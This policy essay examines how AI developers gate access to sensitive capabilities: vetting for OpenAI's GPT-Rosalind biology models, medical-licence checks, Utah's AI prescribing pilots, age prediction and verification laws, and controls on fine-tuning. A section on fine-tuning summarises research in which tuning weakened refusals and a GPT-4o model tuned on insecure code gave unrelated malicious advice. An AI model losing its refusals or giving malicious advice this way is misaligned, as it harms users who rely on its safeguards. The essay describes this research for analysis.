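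After admission, software compares each output with known hazards and looks over longer periods for activity that does not fit the user's declared purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of two users whose outputs resemble viral proteins. One is developing an influenza vaccine, so a reviewer confirms this and the work continues. The other had declared the purpose of analysing mitochondrial genomes, so gets a closer review. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend a user.

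A declared purpose gives the reviewer something to compare with the outputs, but a deployer could defeat the system by declaring a purpose that covers what they want to do. A malicious virologist could register for vaccine development, and the outputs would appear to fit that purpose.

Feldman and colleagues say that hosts could start at once because universities already have hiring procedures, ethics review and biosafety committees. That may be optimistic, because a committee used to reviewing experiments with organisms may not notice anything odd in a request to use software. A university would have a strong incentive to take the job seriously, since everyone who works there could lose access if it repeatedly vouched for problem users. But that threat could also make it reluctant to report a problem it had found itself.

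### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI already runs such a programme for GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life-science research. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) that it trained this model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries and relies on vetting customers as the "primary safeguard". The model should still refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI also monitors for misuse but, unlike with its widely available models, does not use automated monitors to block unsafe answers in real time.

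GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which only approved customers can use, is not dramatically more capable than GPT-5.5, the public general model it is based on. It scored 63.2% on a test of laboratory work, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5, but did worse than GPT-5.5 on a virology test. Much of what approved customers gain may therefore be fewer refusals, as with OpenAI's specialised security models.

Only organisations can apply for GPT-Rosalind. The conditions on OpenAI's *Request access* form include legitimate research with a clear public benefit, controls against misuse by insiders and a named person accountable for safety. The person who submits the form must pass a government ID check. OpenAI lets each organisation choose its individual users, much as Feldman and colleagues propose, but it first examines the organisation's plans and security.

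OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments, and OpenAI monitors it more strictly. Research is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An approval does not automatically cover a whole university, so a biologist in another department can't get access just by having the same kind of email address. Administrators switch the model on for particular people, but they can easily leave someone with access by mistake, because setting one of a person's roles to "off" does not remove access granted by another.

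OpenAI also makes the purpose of the work a condition of access in one programme. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes sponsored access for developers of defences against biological threats. One of the first participants, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences. OpenAI also extended access to selected public-health and biodefence institutions, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States. An application for a specific defensive product gives OpenAI more to examine than a general statement of good intentions, but the same model could also help the applicant with other work.

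OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards, which would apply to everyone if there were no vetting, can cause high friction for some researchers with beneficial projects. It is harder to judge how well the vetting works, because the system card has no figures for how many applicants OpenAI rejects or how much misuse it finds among those it admits.

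### Checking a doctor's licence

A medical licence seems an ideal attribute for an access policy because a public authority issues and can confirm it. In the United States, state medical boards let anyone look up whether a doctor may practise. Clinicians also have a National Provider Identifier, a number that the federal government issues mainly for billing. In 2025 the medical search assistant OpenEvidence used this number to register US clinicians for free, unlimited use.

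The government publishes these numbers in an online directory, so anyone can look up a real doctor's number and enter it. A number therefore doesn't show that the person entering it is the clinician it identifies. The agency that issues the numbers also warns that having one doesn't prove a clinician is licensed.

A developer that wants a reliable check has to match the licence record to the applicant, for instance with photo ID. It also has to repeat the check, because a board may suspend the licence after the doctor signs up. A hospital that deploys the model can do this more easily because it already checks its doctors' licences and controls their logins. The developer can then accept the hospital's word, but it will also be accepting any mistakes the hospital makes.

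### Utah's prescribing software

Utah has to decide whether to trust the software itself. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks only a weekly sample. The pilot lasts one year (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

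This approach replaces a credential with a track record, so it depends on how much reviewers can learn from 100 patients. If the software made a serious error in 3% of cases, the chance of seeing no error among 100 patients would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. A clean first stage would make an error rate above 3% unlikely, and 500 clean cases would make a rate above about 0.6% equally unlikely. This assumes that reviewers notice every error and that later patients resemble earlier ones. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. That risk may be acceptable for skin creams, and it is a good reason to keep the list short.

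The software's permission to prescribe comes from an agreement with the state, not a medical licence. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can agree to apply a state rule differently to one AI product, temporarily and under supervision, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. The agreement gives the permission to the company, while the physicians who review its work practise under their own licences.

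Liability is less clear. As long as a physician approves every prescription, an injured patient can sue a licensed person or report them to the medical board. In the last stage, most prescriptions reach patients without a physician seeing them, so the company is the more obvious target for a claim. But an agreement about professional rules does not necessarily decide who pays damages, and this may stay uncertain until a court hears a case.

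An earlier Utah pilot shows that such permissions can be contested. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions that a licensed provider originally wrote for chronic conditions. The parties to the *Doctronic Final Agreement* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026) are the company, the state's AI office and its licensing division. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, reports that physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and that reviewers later sample about 10%.

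In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended in a letter that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The consumer group Public Citizen also objected, arguing in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often requires individual judgement, because the patient's condition may have changed or a laboratory test may be overdue. Doctronic's permission is valid under state law even though most of the board that oversees doctors thought it unwise.

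### Most rejected applicants are honest

Any check on applicants makes two kinds of mistake, and their effects depend on how rare malicious applicants are. Suppose that 100,000 people apply for a restricted capability and 100 of them are malicious. The check rejects 95% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones. (These figures are invented.)

| | Malicious | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 99,900 |
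| Rejected | 95 | 1,998 |
| Admitted | 5 | 97,902 |

The check reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. A rejected applicant is about 45 times as likely to be malicious as the average applicant, but 1,998 of the 2,093 people it rejects, or about 95%, are honest.

This is a strong argument for appeals, which OpenAI did not allow in August for people who failed its identity check for security work. Suppose a careful second review admits 90% of the honest people whom the first check rejected, along with five of the 95 malicious ones. About 1,800 more honest applicants would get access, but the number of malicious users would double from five to ten. That seems worthwhile for most capabilities, though it may not be for the design of dangerous pathogens, because one additional malicious user could do enormous harm.

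The 95% figure is the most open to doubt because it is a single rate for all malicious applicants. Suppose 20 of the 100 are real scientists with university posts. The check would pass practically all of them. If it stopped 95% of the other 80, 24 malicious applicants would get in instead of five. Stricter identity checks would catch some of the four impostors but none of the 20 insiders.

### Lent credentials, excluded researchers and surveillance

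An approved scientist can lend a login or lose it to a thief. OpenAI forbids GPT-Rosalind customers to share credentials and requires them to remove access from people who no longer need it. The monitoring that Feldman and colleagues propose would help in some cases. If a thief took over the mitochondria researcher's account and began designing viral proteins, the change would stand out. Someone from the same field who borrowed the account would be much harder to notice.

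The checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. Carter and Butchello write that measures of legitimacy are often biased towards established, well-funded institutions and against newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts they interviewed wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to evaluate applicants. Carter and Butchello also write that an API can widen access, because many scientists lack the computers or the skills to run a downloaded model. At the higher risk levels, though, an API helps only those who can pass the check.

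For independent researchers, Feldman and colleagues suggest sponsorship, in which an institution vets an outsider and answers for any misuse. They would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, which seems a mistake. A university may refuse because it would gain nothing and could get the blame, so a refusal may have more to do with the applicant's connections than with the danger. They also argue that people without an institution have little reason to use tools that could design a pandemic agent. This is persuasive for the most dangerous models but much less so for small protein models, which a self-employed biologist might well need.

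OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme accepts qualified applicants from anywhere in the world, but OpenAI says its Rosalind Academic Plan, which includes free seats, is only for laboratories at US universities. A laboratory elsewhere needs an Enterprise or Business agreement and must show the required governance and security. This may be difficult for a small institute in a poor country, even if nobody there is excluded by nationality.

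Identity checks also create a record of who asked what. In biology this record can contain unpublished ideas, and long-term monitoring requires someone to keep it. A few participants in Carter and Butchello's project raised the possibility of linking the monitoring to law enforcement where warranted. Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of people who have lost access through misuse, so that a banned user cannot move to another platform. A mistaken entry would block an honest scientist in the same way. Their proposal requires human review before any suspension, which should reduce such mistakes, but a shared list would also need a quick way to correct them.

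Feldman and colleagues point out that banks verify every customer and that payments still work worldwide. This suggests that people tolerate identity checks, but it does not show how many criminals the checks catch. A scientist's questions may also reveal more than a list of payments. To protect privacy, the university could keep the researcher's name while the host sees only a numbered account, and the two would be connected only if a reviewer found a good reason. Institutional vouching makes this possible in principle, but shared exclusion lists would make it harder, because other hosts need a name to recognise a banned user.

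## How does a user's age change what a deployer may offer?

Applicants want the developer to know about their licence or university post, but age is a fact about the users, whom the developer may never deal with. A tutoring company that builds on somebody else's model can prove that it is a real business, but an age rule depends on how old its pupils are. A rule for minors also affects adults, because a service has to sort everyone by age to find the minors, and most adults don't want to show a chatbot any identity document.

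Unlike checks on penetration testers, which protect other people from the applicant, age limits mostly protect the user from the product. Many people might try to evade an age limit, and they are more likely to be curious 15-year-olds than criminals.

### Ways to learn a user's age

The cheapest way to check a user's age is to ask for a date of birth. This costs almost nothing and collects little data, but any child who can work out a qualifying birth year can get past it by lying. How often the check fails depends mainly on how much children want what it restricts.

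Predicting age from behaviour requires no effort from the user. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics someone talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave. The main cost is building the software, so prediction suits a service with hundreds of millions of accounts better than a small app with little history to learn from. The system has to analyse how people use the product, a privacy burden that is easy to overlook because nobody has to upload anything.

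The best available error rate for ChatGPT's age detection is second-hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. About 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would misclassify roughly 12 million of them. The article doesn't include a rate for adults mistaken for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen version who felt that proving their age would invade their privacy.

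Software can also estimate age from a face. In a 2024 evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best program was off by an average of 3.1 years on visa photos, down from 4.3 years a decade earlier. Errors were almost always larger for women. Such a program can tell a child of ten from an adult but not a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Services can allow for this by asking everyone who looks younger than, say, 25 for further proof, but then people in their early twenties have to provide it too. The check takes seconds and need not reveal a name, but the user has to send a picture of their face.

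An identity document gives a user's exact date of birth, and requiring a matching selfie makes it harder to use someone else's document. This check also costs more. Wybitul's estimate of under two dollars per identity check is small for a security firm's account but large for a free chatbot with a million users. Checking documents also intrudes most on privacy, since they usually carry a name and a photograph, and it excludes adults who have no suitable document. Stored copies can leak too. A 2025 breach involving the chat service Discord exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, and Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* cites it as an example of the risk when individual sites check ages.

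In the last method, a parent enters the child's age when setting up a phone, and the operating system or app store tells each app only the user's age bracket. The app gets very little data and pays almost nothing. Accuracy depends on whoever set up the device, and if a child borrows a parent's tablet, apps are told the user is an adult. California will not require such a signal until January 2027, so nobody has yet measured how often it will be wrong there.

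OpenAI combines several of these methods. It places users in the teen version if they say they are between 13 and 17 or if its predictor classifies them as minors. An adult placed there by mistake can verify their age through the outside company Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it would default to the under-18 experience when it could not confidently confirm a user's age.

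### What a fairly good predictor does to a million users

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 100,000 of them are minors. Its predictor flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. (These rates are invented.)

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Flagged and restricted | 90,000 | 45,000 |
| Not flagged | 10,000 | 855,000 |

The predictor misses 10,000 minors and restricts 45,000 adults. Adults make up a third of the 135,000 people it restricts, even though it misclassifies only one adult in twenty, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

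The operator can make the predictor more cautious. If it flagged 97% of minors and 15% of adults, it would miss only 3,000 minors but restrict 135,000 adults. For each additional minor it caught, about 13 more adults would lose normal access. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the restriction. More break reminders would be a small burden on those adults, but being unable to discuss violent novels they are writing may not be.

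Verification afterwards corrects only one of the two errors, the restriction of adults. If half of the 45,000 adults send a selfie and pass, 22,500 remain restricted, some of them because they would rather accept the teen version than show their face. The 10,000 missed minors are never asked to verify, because the system classified them as adults. The selfie check can also give more minors the adult version. If 20,000 of the flagged minors try it and it wrongly passes 10%, that adds 2,000. At OpenAI, that mistake may last, because the company stops running age prediction on an account after its owner verifies.

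The mix of users matters as much as the software. If the same predictor ran on a homework app where 900,000 of the million users were minors, it would wrongly restrict 5,000 adults and treat 90,000 minors as adults. Such an app should probably treat everyone as a minor by default and let adults request more access.

### What the companies change for minors

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a separate version of the chatbot on 18 August. This version reduces graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. The model should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the model should not call itself a friend either.

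If a teenager appears to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, ChatGPT can also suggest Study Mode, which asks guiding questions instead of giving the solution. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they cannot read the conversations. OpenAI shows no ads in the teen version.

Few of these are capabilities of the kind the security programmes cover. ChatGPT can still solve a teenager's algebra problem, but the age rule changes how it responds. This makes the rule harder to test than a block on exploit code, because "encouraging emotional dependence" is a pattern across many conversations and may not show in any single answer.

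ChatGPT for Teens did badly in its first outside tests. In October, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that guardrails OpenAI had described did not work as promised. Identifying minors correctly is therefore not enough, because the safety of the 90,000 minors whom the predictor catches in the example still depends on the version they are given.

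Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18 in November 2025, after limiting them to two hours a day. It kept other features, such as guided stories. The company had faced lawsuits from parents. A ban does not depend on the model following subtle instructions about relationships, but minors lose harmless conversations too, and the company still has to find out which users are minors.

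A deployer may also offer adults more than it offers minors. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously objected in January, partly because it expected minors to get around the age check, according to the Wall Street Journal. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely after two delays. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) found that it still had no launch date in September.

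An age predictor that misclassifies 12% of minors as adults is still useful for adding protection, because without it the service would have only stated birth dates to go by. It is much less suitable for unlocking erotica, because every minor it misses would get something that OpenAI had previously withheld from everyone. A developer could instead unlock erotica only for adults who prove their age, but this would put off many adults.

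### Age and the programming interface

ChatGPT's age predictor works on ChatGPT accounts. When a pupil types a question into a tutoring app built on an OpenAI model, the request reaches OpenAI under the app's digital key, so the predictor has no ChatGPT account history to examine. The deployer may know the pupil's exact age from the school, but the model receives it only if the deployer includes it, for example in the standing instructions sent with each request. Otherwise, the model has to infer the pupil's age from clues such as a mention of a ninth-grade teacher.

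Even an honest signal of this kind is only a claim by the deployer. A companion app that wants to keep its teenage customers could describe them all as adults, and the developer would have little besides the conversations to check that against.

Developers therefore rely on their terms. Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults but allows organisations to build products for minors on its models. In its guidelines, it asks these organisations for safeguards such as age verification, content filtering and monitoring, and requires them to comply with children's privacy law. Google's 2025 terms for the Gemini API were stricter and barred customers from using it in apps aimed at, or likely to attract, people under 18. This meant Google didn't have to rely on deployers to protect minors, as Anthropic does, but it also excluded tutoring apps that might have protected them well.

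The operating system's age signal could help, because the deployer would no longer have to rely on the user's claim at sign-up or on its own guess. But the signal goes only to the app, not to the model. If a tutoring app receives "at least 13 but under 16" from a phone, its deployer still has to decide what to tell the model.

### Who bears the legal duty

Most of the laws put the duty on the deployer. For ChatGPT that is OpenAI, but for an independent companion app built on an OpenAI model, the duty falls mainly on the app's owner.

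| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who bears the main duty | Age check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Deployer of a companion chatbot | Not required |
| California AB 1043 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Operating-system provider or app store, then the app's maker | Age stated at device setup |
| US GUARD Act | Senate bill, not law | Deployer of a companion chatbot | Required, more than a stated birth date |
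| US KIDS Act | Passed the House, not law | Online platforms | Not explicitly required |
| UK Online Safety Act | Age checks for pornography since July 2025 | Deployer | Required for pornography |
| Australian industry codes | Rules for companion chatbots since March 2026 | Deployer, with separate duties for app stores and device makers | Required for sexual and some other harmful material |
| EU AI Act | Ban on exploiting age-related vulnerability since February 2025 | Provider and deployer | No general requirement |

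SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many sessions. Lisson, Feinstein and Floyd note in *SB 243* that the law exempts several common applications, including those used only for certain tasks. Operators need a protocol for users in crisis and must tell people that they are talking to an AI. TechInformed reports that operators must also remind children of this every three hours, and that users who can show an injury from a breach can sue. The special duties towards minors apply only when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never asks users their age has an advantage over one that does.

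AB 1043 may close that loophole by requiring operating systems to send apps a signal of the user's age. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes the signal as non-identifying, with brackets for under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and adults. (The statute calls the recipients "developers", meaning app developers, who are usually deployers of AI models.) According to IEEE's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*, the signal may change how a business comes to have "actual knowledge" of a user's age under existing privacy laws. If courts read SB 243 in the same way, a companion app that receives "under 13" from a phone will no longer be able to claim it didn't know the user was a child. Tech Newsday's *California mandates OS-level age signals for app developers by 2027* (2026) notes that AB 1043's definition of an operating-system provider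 includes Linux distributions, some of which volunteers maintain.

The strictest U.S. federal proposal is the Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025). Anyone offering an AI companion would have to freeze existing accounts until users proved they were adults, and check them again periodically. The repeat checks could catch accounts that had since passed to a minor in the family.

The Judiciary Committee changed the bill considerably before reporting it to the full Senate in May 2026. The original required age checks for nearly every general chatbot, while the new version requires them only for companion chatbots. The original also made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot with reckless disregard for certain risks to minors. In the new version, the crime is making such a chatbot publicly available, with fines of up to $250,000. The original clearly covered a company that trains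 a model and sells access only to other businesses, but the new version probably doesn't.

The new definition of a companion also depends on behaviour. It covers a chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship and shows persistent affection, handles emotional disclosures, or presents itself as a character or social being with a lasting persona. A developer that forbids its model to call itself a friend, as OpenAI does for teenagers, makes its product less likely to meet this definition. That may be what the senators want, but a general chatbot that remembers its users and discusses their worries would still be a borderline case.

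The age signal under California's AB 1043 would probably not satisfy the GUARD Act. The bill allows a deployer to use age data from an operating system or app store if the data comes from a verified form of identification, but AB 1043 doesn't require any document to establish a user's age bracket. A deployer might have to ask for ID even after the user's phone has sent an age bracket.

The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in January. Other proposals face the same deadline. The House passed the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 in June, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). The act would require parental controls for AI chatbots and other services, and would let states keep stricter laws. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee then advanced four rival bills,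 some of which cover chatbots. In November, senators hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill, but the measure described in Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026) would help victims of child abuse sue platforms and does not deal with age checks for chatbots.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to word such laws to exempt some of their key products. Such exemptions would go in definitions like the one in the GUARD Act.

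British and Australian rules are based on the material a chatbot can provide rather than its relationship with the user. For pornography, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, accepts several kinds of age check, including facial age estimation and ID matching, but not a stated birth date. As passed, the Online Safety Act did not cover a chatbot that only talks to one user, does not search the web and cannot produce pornography. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap for illegal content. Australia's codes explicitly include companion chatbots and cover material about self-harm as well as sex. The country's minimum age of 16 applies to social media accounts, not to chatbots as such.

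The EU has no general requirement that chatbots check users' ages. Its AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability because of their age in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to protect minors. Deployers therefore have more freedom to choose a method but less certainty about whether it is enough.

### The free-speech and privacy objections

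Civil-liberties groups object to both open and hidden pressure to verify users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) considers AB 1043 unconstitutional because it would sort people by age and keep young people from lawful speech. In July, California's legislature dropped language from an amending bill that would have expanded the scheme. EFF believed this language would have added to the threats people face "just to browse the internet", and it still opposes the underlying law.

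Joe Mullin of EFF argued that the KIDS Act would push platforms to check ages without explicitly requiring it, because a company that may be held liable for what it "knows" about a user will gather evidence in advance. This prediction seems right for cautious companies. It also applies to deployers, who are often small and cannot afford a long dispute over what they should have known from a phone's signal.

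Supporters of AB 1043 can reply that without a single age signal from the phone, every app would check ages separately. On this view the law protects privacy, because apps receive an age bracket that doesn't identify the user instead of each collecting a copy of a passport. This is a strong reply to the complaint about data, but it doesn't answer the complaint about speech, because a 15-year-old whose age signal is completely private can still lose access to a conversation they may lawfully have.

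In June 2025 the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to verify their visitors' ages. The ruling supports laws confined to sexual material that states may already keep from minors. It gives much weaker support to a ban on AI companions for minors, who could lawfully read most of the same conversations in a book. Defenders of the GUARD Act would say that the simulated relationship causes the harm, not the words, and the bill's findings describe companions as manipulating emotions and exploiting children's developmental vulnerabilities. It is unsettled whether courts will accept this distinction for a product made entirely of words.

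Critics also doubt that the checks protect children. Ambrose, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that legislators are copying ineffective measures from social media, including age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose recommends transparency, targeted safeguards and tools for parents. But parental tools mainly help children whose parents use them. Parents can also disagree with legislators about what those tools should do. Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, objects to a Senate bill that would write the parents' role into federal law.

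Predicting users' ages spares them from showing a document, but it reduces their privacy because the company analyzes their activity. OpenAI users can stop the company from inferring their age this way by verifying with Persona, if their account has that option. Verification requires a one-time check of their face or ID. Many adults would probably prefer an age signal from their phone to either method, provided they did not have to show the same ID first.

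## Which rules still bind a model after someone has fine-tuned it?

The rules that still apply to a fine-tuned model depend mostly on who holds the new weights. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training data, and the developer or a cloud company trains the model on its own servers, keeps the new weights and runs the tuned model for the customer. The host can therefore still filter the model's answers or switch it off. In open-weight fine-tuning, the deployer downloads the original weights, trains them wherever it likes and keeps the result, so the developer has little control over the tuned model beyond the terms of its licence.

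### Fine-tuning can weaken refusals

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and further training can undo some of this, either on purpose or by accident. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless instruction data. Both models became more willing to answer harmful requests, though less so than after training on harmful examples.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025), researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. As a side effect, the tuned model sometimes gave malicious advice in answer to questions unrelated to code. A filter that looks for violent or hateful training data could easily miss a file of insecure code.

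A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters may get better summaries, but the tuned model may also refuse fewer requests than the version its developer tested. Someone has to test it again. A host can require this, but nobody can make the hospital do it if it trained downloaded weights on its own computers.

### Who still offers hosted fine-tuning

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it also excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs. Existing tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. It will retire GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who tunes that model just before the 6 January cutoff will be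 able to use the result for little more than a week.

The large cloud companies still offer fine-tuning. In May 2026, Microsoft listed reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, in which a model learns from graded attempts instead of sample answers, as generally available but "gated". It also let current customers keep training GPT-4o, as the Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*. On Amazon's Bedrock service, customers can tune Amazon's own Nova models and, since February, some open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models* (2026). A customer who dislikes Amazon's rules can download Qwen or gpt-oss and train it elsewhere, but cannot do this with GPT-5.

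### From training data to suspension

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two automatic checks, using GPT-4o and GPT-4 as its examples. Before training starts, software screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails and the customer learns which categories caused the failure. After training, the software runs simulated conversations with the tuned model and measures how often it gives harmful answers in the same four categories. Microsoft blocks deployment if the rate is too high. Customers cannot adjust the thresholds. They do not pay for a run that fails.

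These categories fit some deployers badly. A psychiatric clinic that trains a model on its own notes could fail the self-harm check for good reasons. A company that trains a model on exploit code might pass both checks, since neither covers cybersecurity. The checks mainly cover offensive or upsetting content, so they are a poor measure of whether a customer has strengthened a restricted capability. OpenAI avoids this problem with its Daybreak Red models by not letting customers fine-tune them.

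The host's usual rules still apply to a tuned model that passes. Microsoft filters prompts and answers in real time for both tuned and untuned models, and looks for repeated behaviour that suggests a breach of its code of conduct. If it finds any, it may select a sample of the customer's requests for review, first by an AI model and then, if necessary, by authorised employees. Some customers can get approval to opt out of the human review and the storage that goes with it, though automated review may continue. If Microsoft detects abuse, it can slow the customer's service or suspend the account.

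Microsoft does not pass prompts, answers or training data to OpenAI or any other developer whose models it sells in this way. This protects a hospital's letters, but it also means OpenAI depends on Microsoft to notice misuse of a tuned GPT model on Microsoft's servers.

### What a customer's own administrator can block

A company may want stricter limits for its staff than the host imposes. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for other businesses, lets administrators on its Enterprise plan allow or deny each model separately for ordinary use, a fast mode, dedicated deployments and training. For example, a bank could let its employees send questions to a Qwen model but not train it.

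Everything is allowed until an administrator writes a policy, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The administrator can reverse this by denying all models and listing the approved ones. The policy covers the whole account, so the bank cannot reserve training for its research team. Changes usually reach every server within minutes but can take up to an hour for an idle digital key, so the policy is a poor emergency stop.

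Amazon's SageMaker JumpStart, another service for running and tuning models, lets administrators set different rules for different people. Some of its models are "gated", meaning that users must accept the developer's licence before using them. According to AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, anyone who accepts can also fine-tune the model by default. An administrator can block training jobs on gated models by attaching a rule to a person's role, or can set up a private catalogue of approved models. These controls are useful legally as well as technically, because an employee who clicks "accept" may be committing the employer to the licence.

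Both services apply their controls to whole models, so an administrator who lets the research team train a model cannot specify that the model may learn to summarise contracts but not to write exploits.

### Licences that follow the weights

Developers of open-weight models have tried to get some of the same control through use-based licences, which let anyone download, change and share a model but forbid particular uses. The best-known examples are Meta's licence for its Llama models, Google's terms for the earlier Gemma models and the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) family. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found RAIL licences on 12.1% of the models on Hugging Face, and similar bans on defamation and harassment in the Llama, Gemma and RAIL terms.

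Most of these restrictions depend on what the deployer does with the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of an electricity company that wants to manage a city's grid with Llama. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids this because the company would be using the model to operate critical infrastructure. The company could still use Llama for work unrelated to running the grid. Researchers and public bodies whose projects fall under a ban can ask Meta for permission, and Meta considers each request case by case.

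At least one restriction depends on where the deployer is based. Meta does not license its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, to companies based in the EU. An American company can build a product on one of these models and sell it in the EU. An EU company can use that product, but it cannot build the same product from the weights itself.

Google tries to extend its conditions to every derivative of Gemma through the *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the versions before Gemma 4. A software firm that tunes Gemma 3 on medical letters and publishes the result must include Google's use restrictions in its own agreement as an enforceable provision, tell recipients about the restrictions, give them a copy of Google's terms and mark the files it changed. A clinic that downloads the tuned model and offers it to other clinics over the internet must pass on the restrictions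 too, because the terms count hosting as a form of distribution. The terms also cover a new model trained on Gemma's answers to behave like Gemma, even if it contains none of Gemma's weights.

If the firm breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement. The firm must then stop using Gemma and delete every copy, including its tuned versions. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could do so on its own cloud, but it has no way to remotely restrict a copy on the clinic's server unless the developer has built some kind of lock into the weights.

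### Would the terms hold up in court?

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) doubts that many of these policies are enforceable. Its argument starts from copyright, the usual basis of software licences. Copying a protected program without permission is an infringement, so its licence can be enforced even against someone who never agreed to it. But copyright requires a human author, and a training process produces a model's weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights, and Chae and colleagues think it probably doesn't.

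Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract, which requires some form of agreement. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a user could find only by following a link. In the medical example, suppose the software firm drops Google's terms and uploads its tuned model under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that permits any use. Google has a fairly good case against the firm if the firm accepted the terms when it downloaded Gemma. Its case against the clinic is weaker because the clinic can reply that it saw only the MIT licence, even though Google's terms are written to bind anyone who uses Gemma, "regardless of the source that you obtained it from".

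### Do people keep to them?

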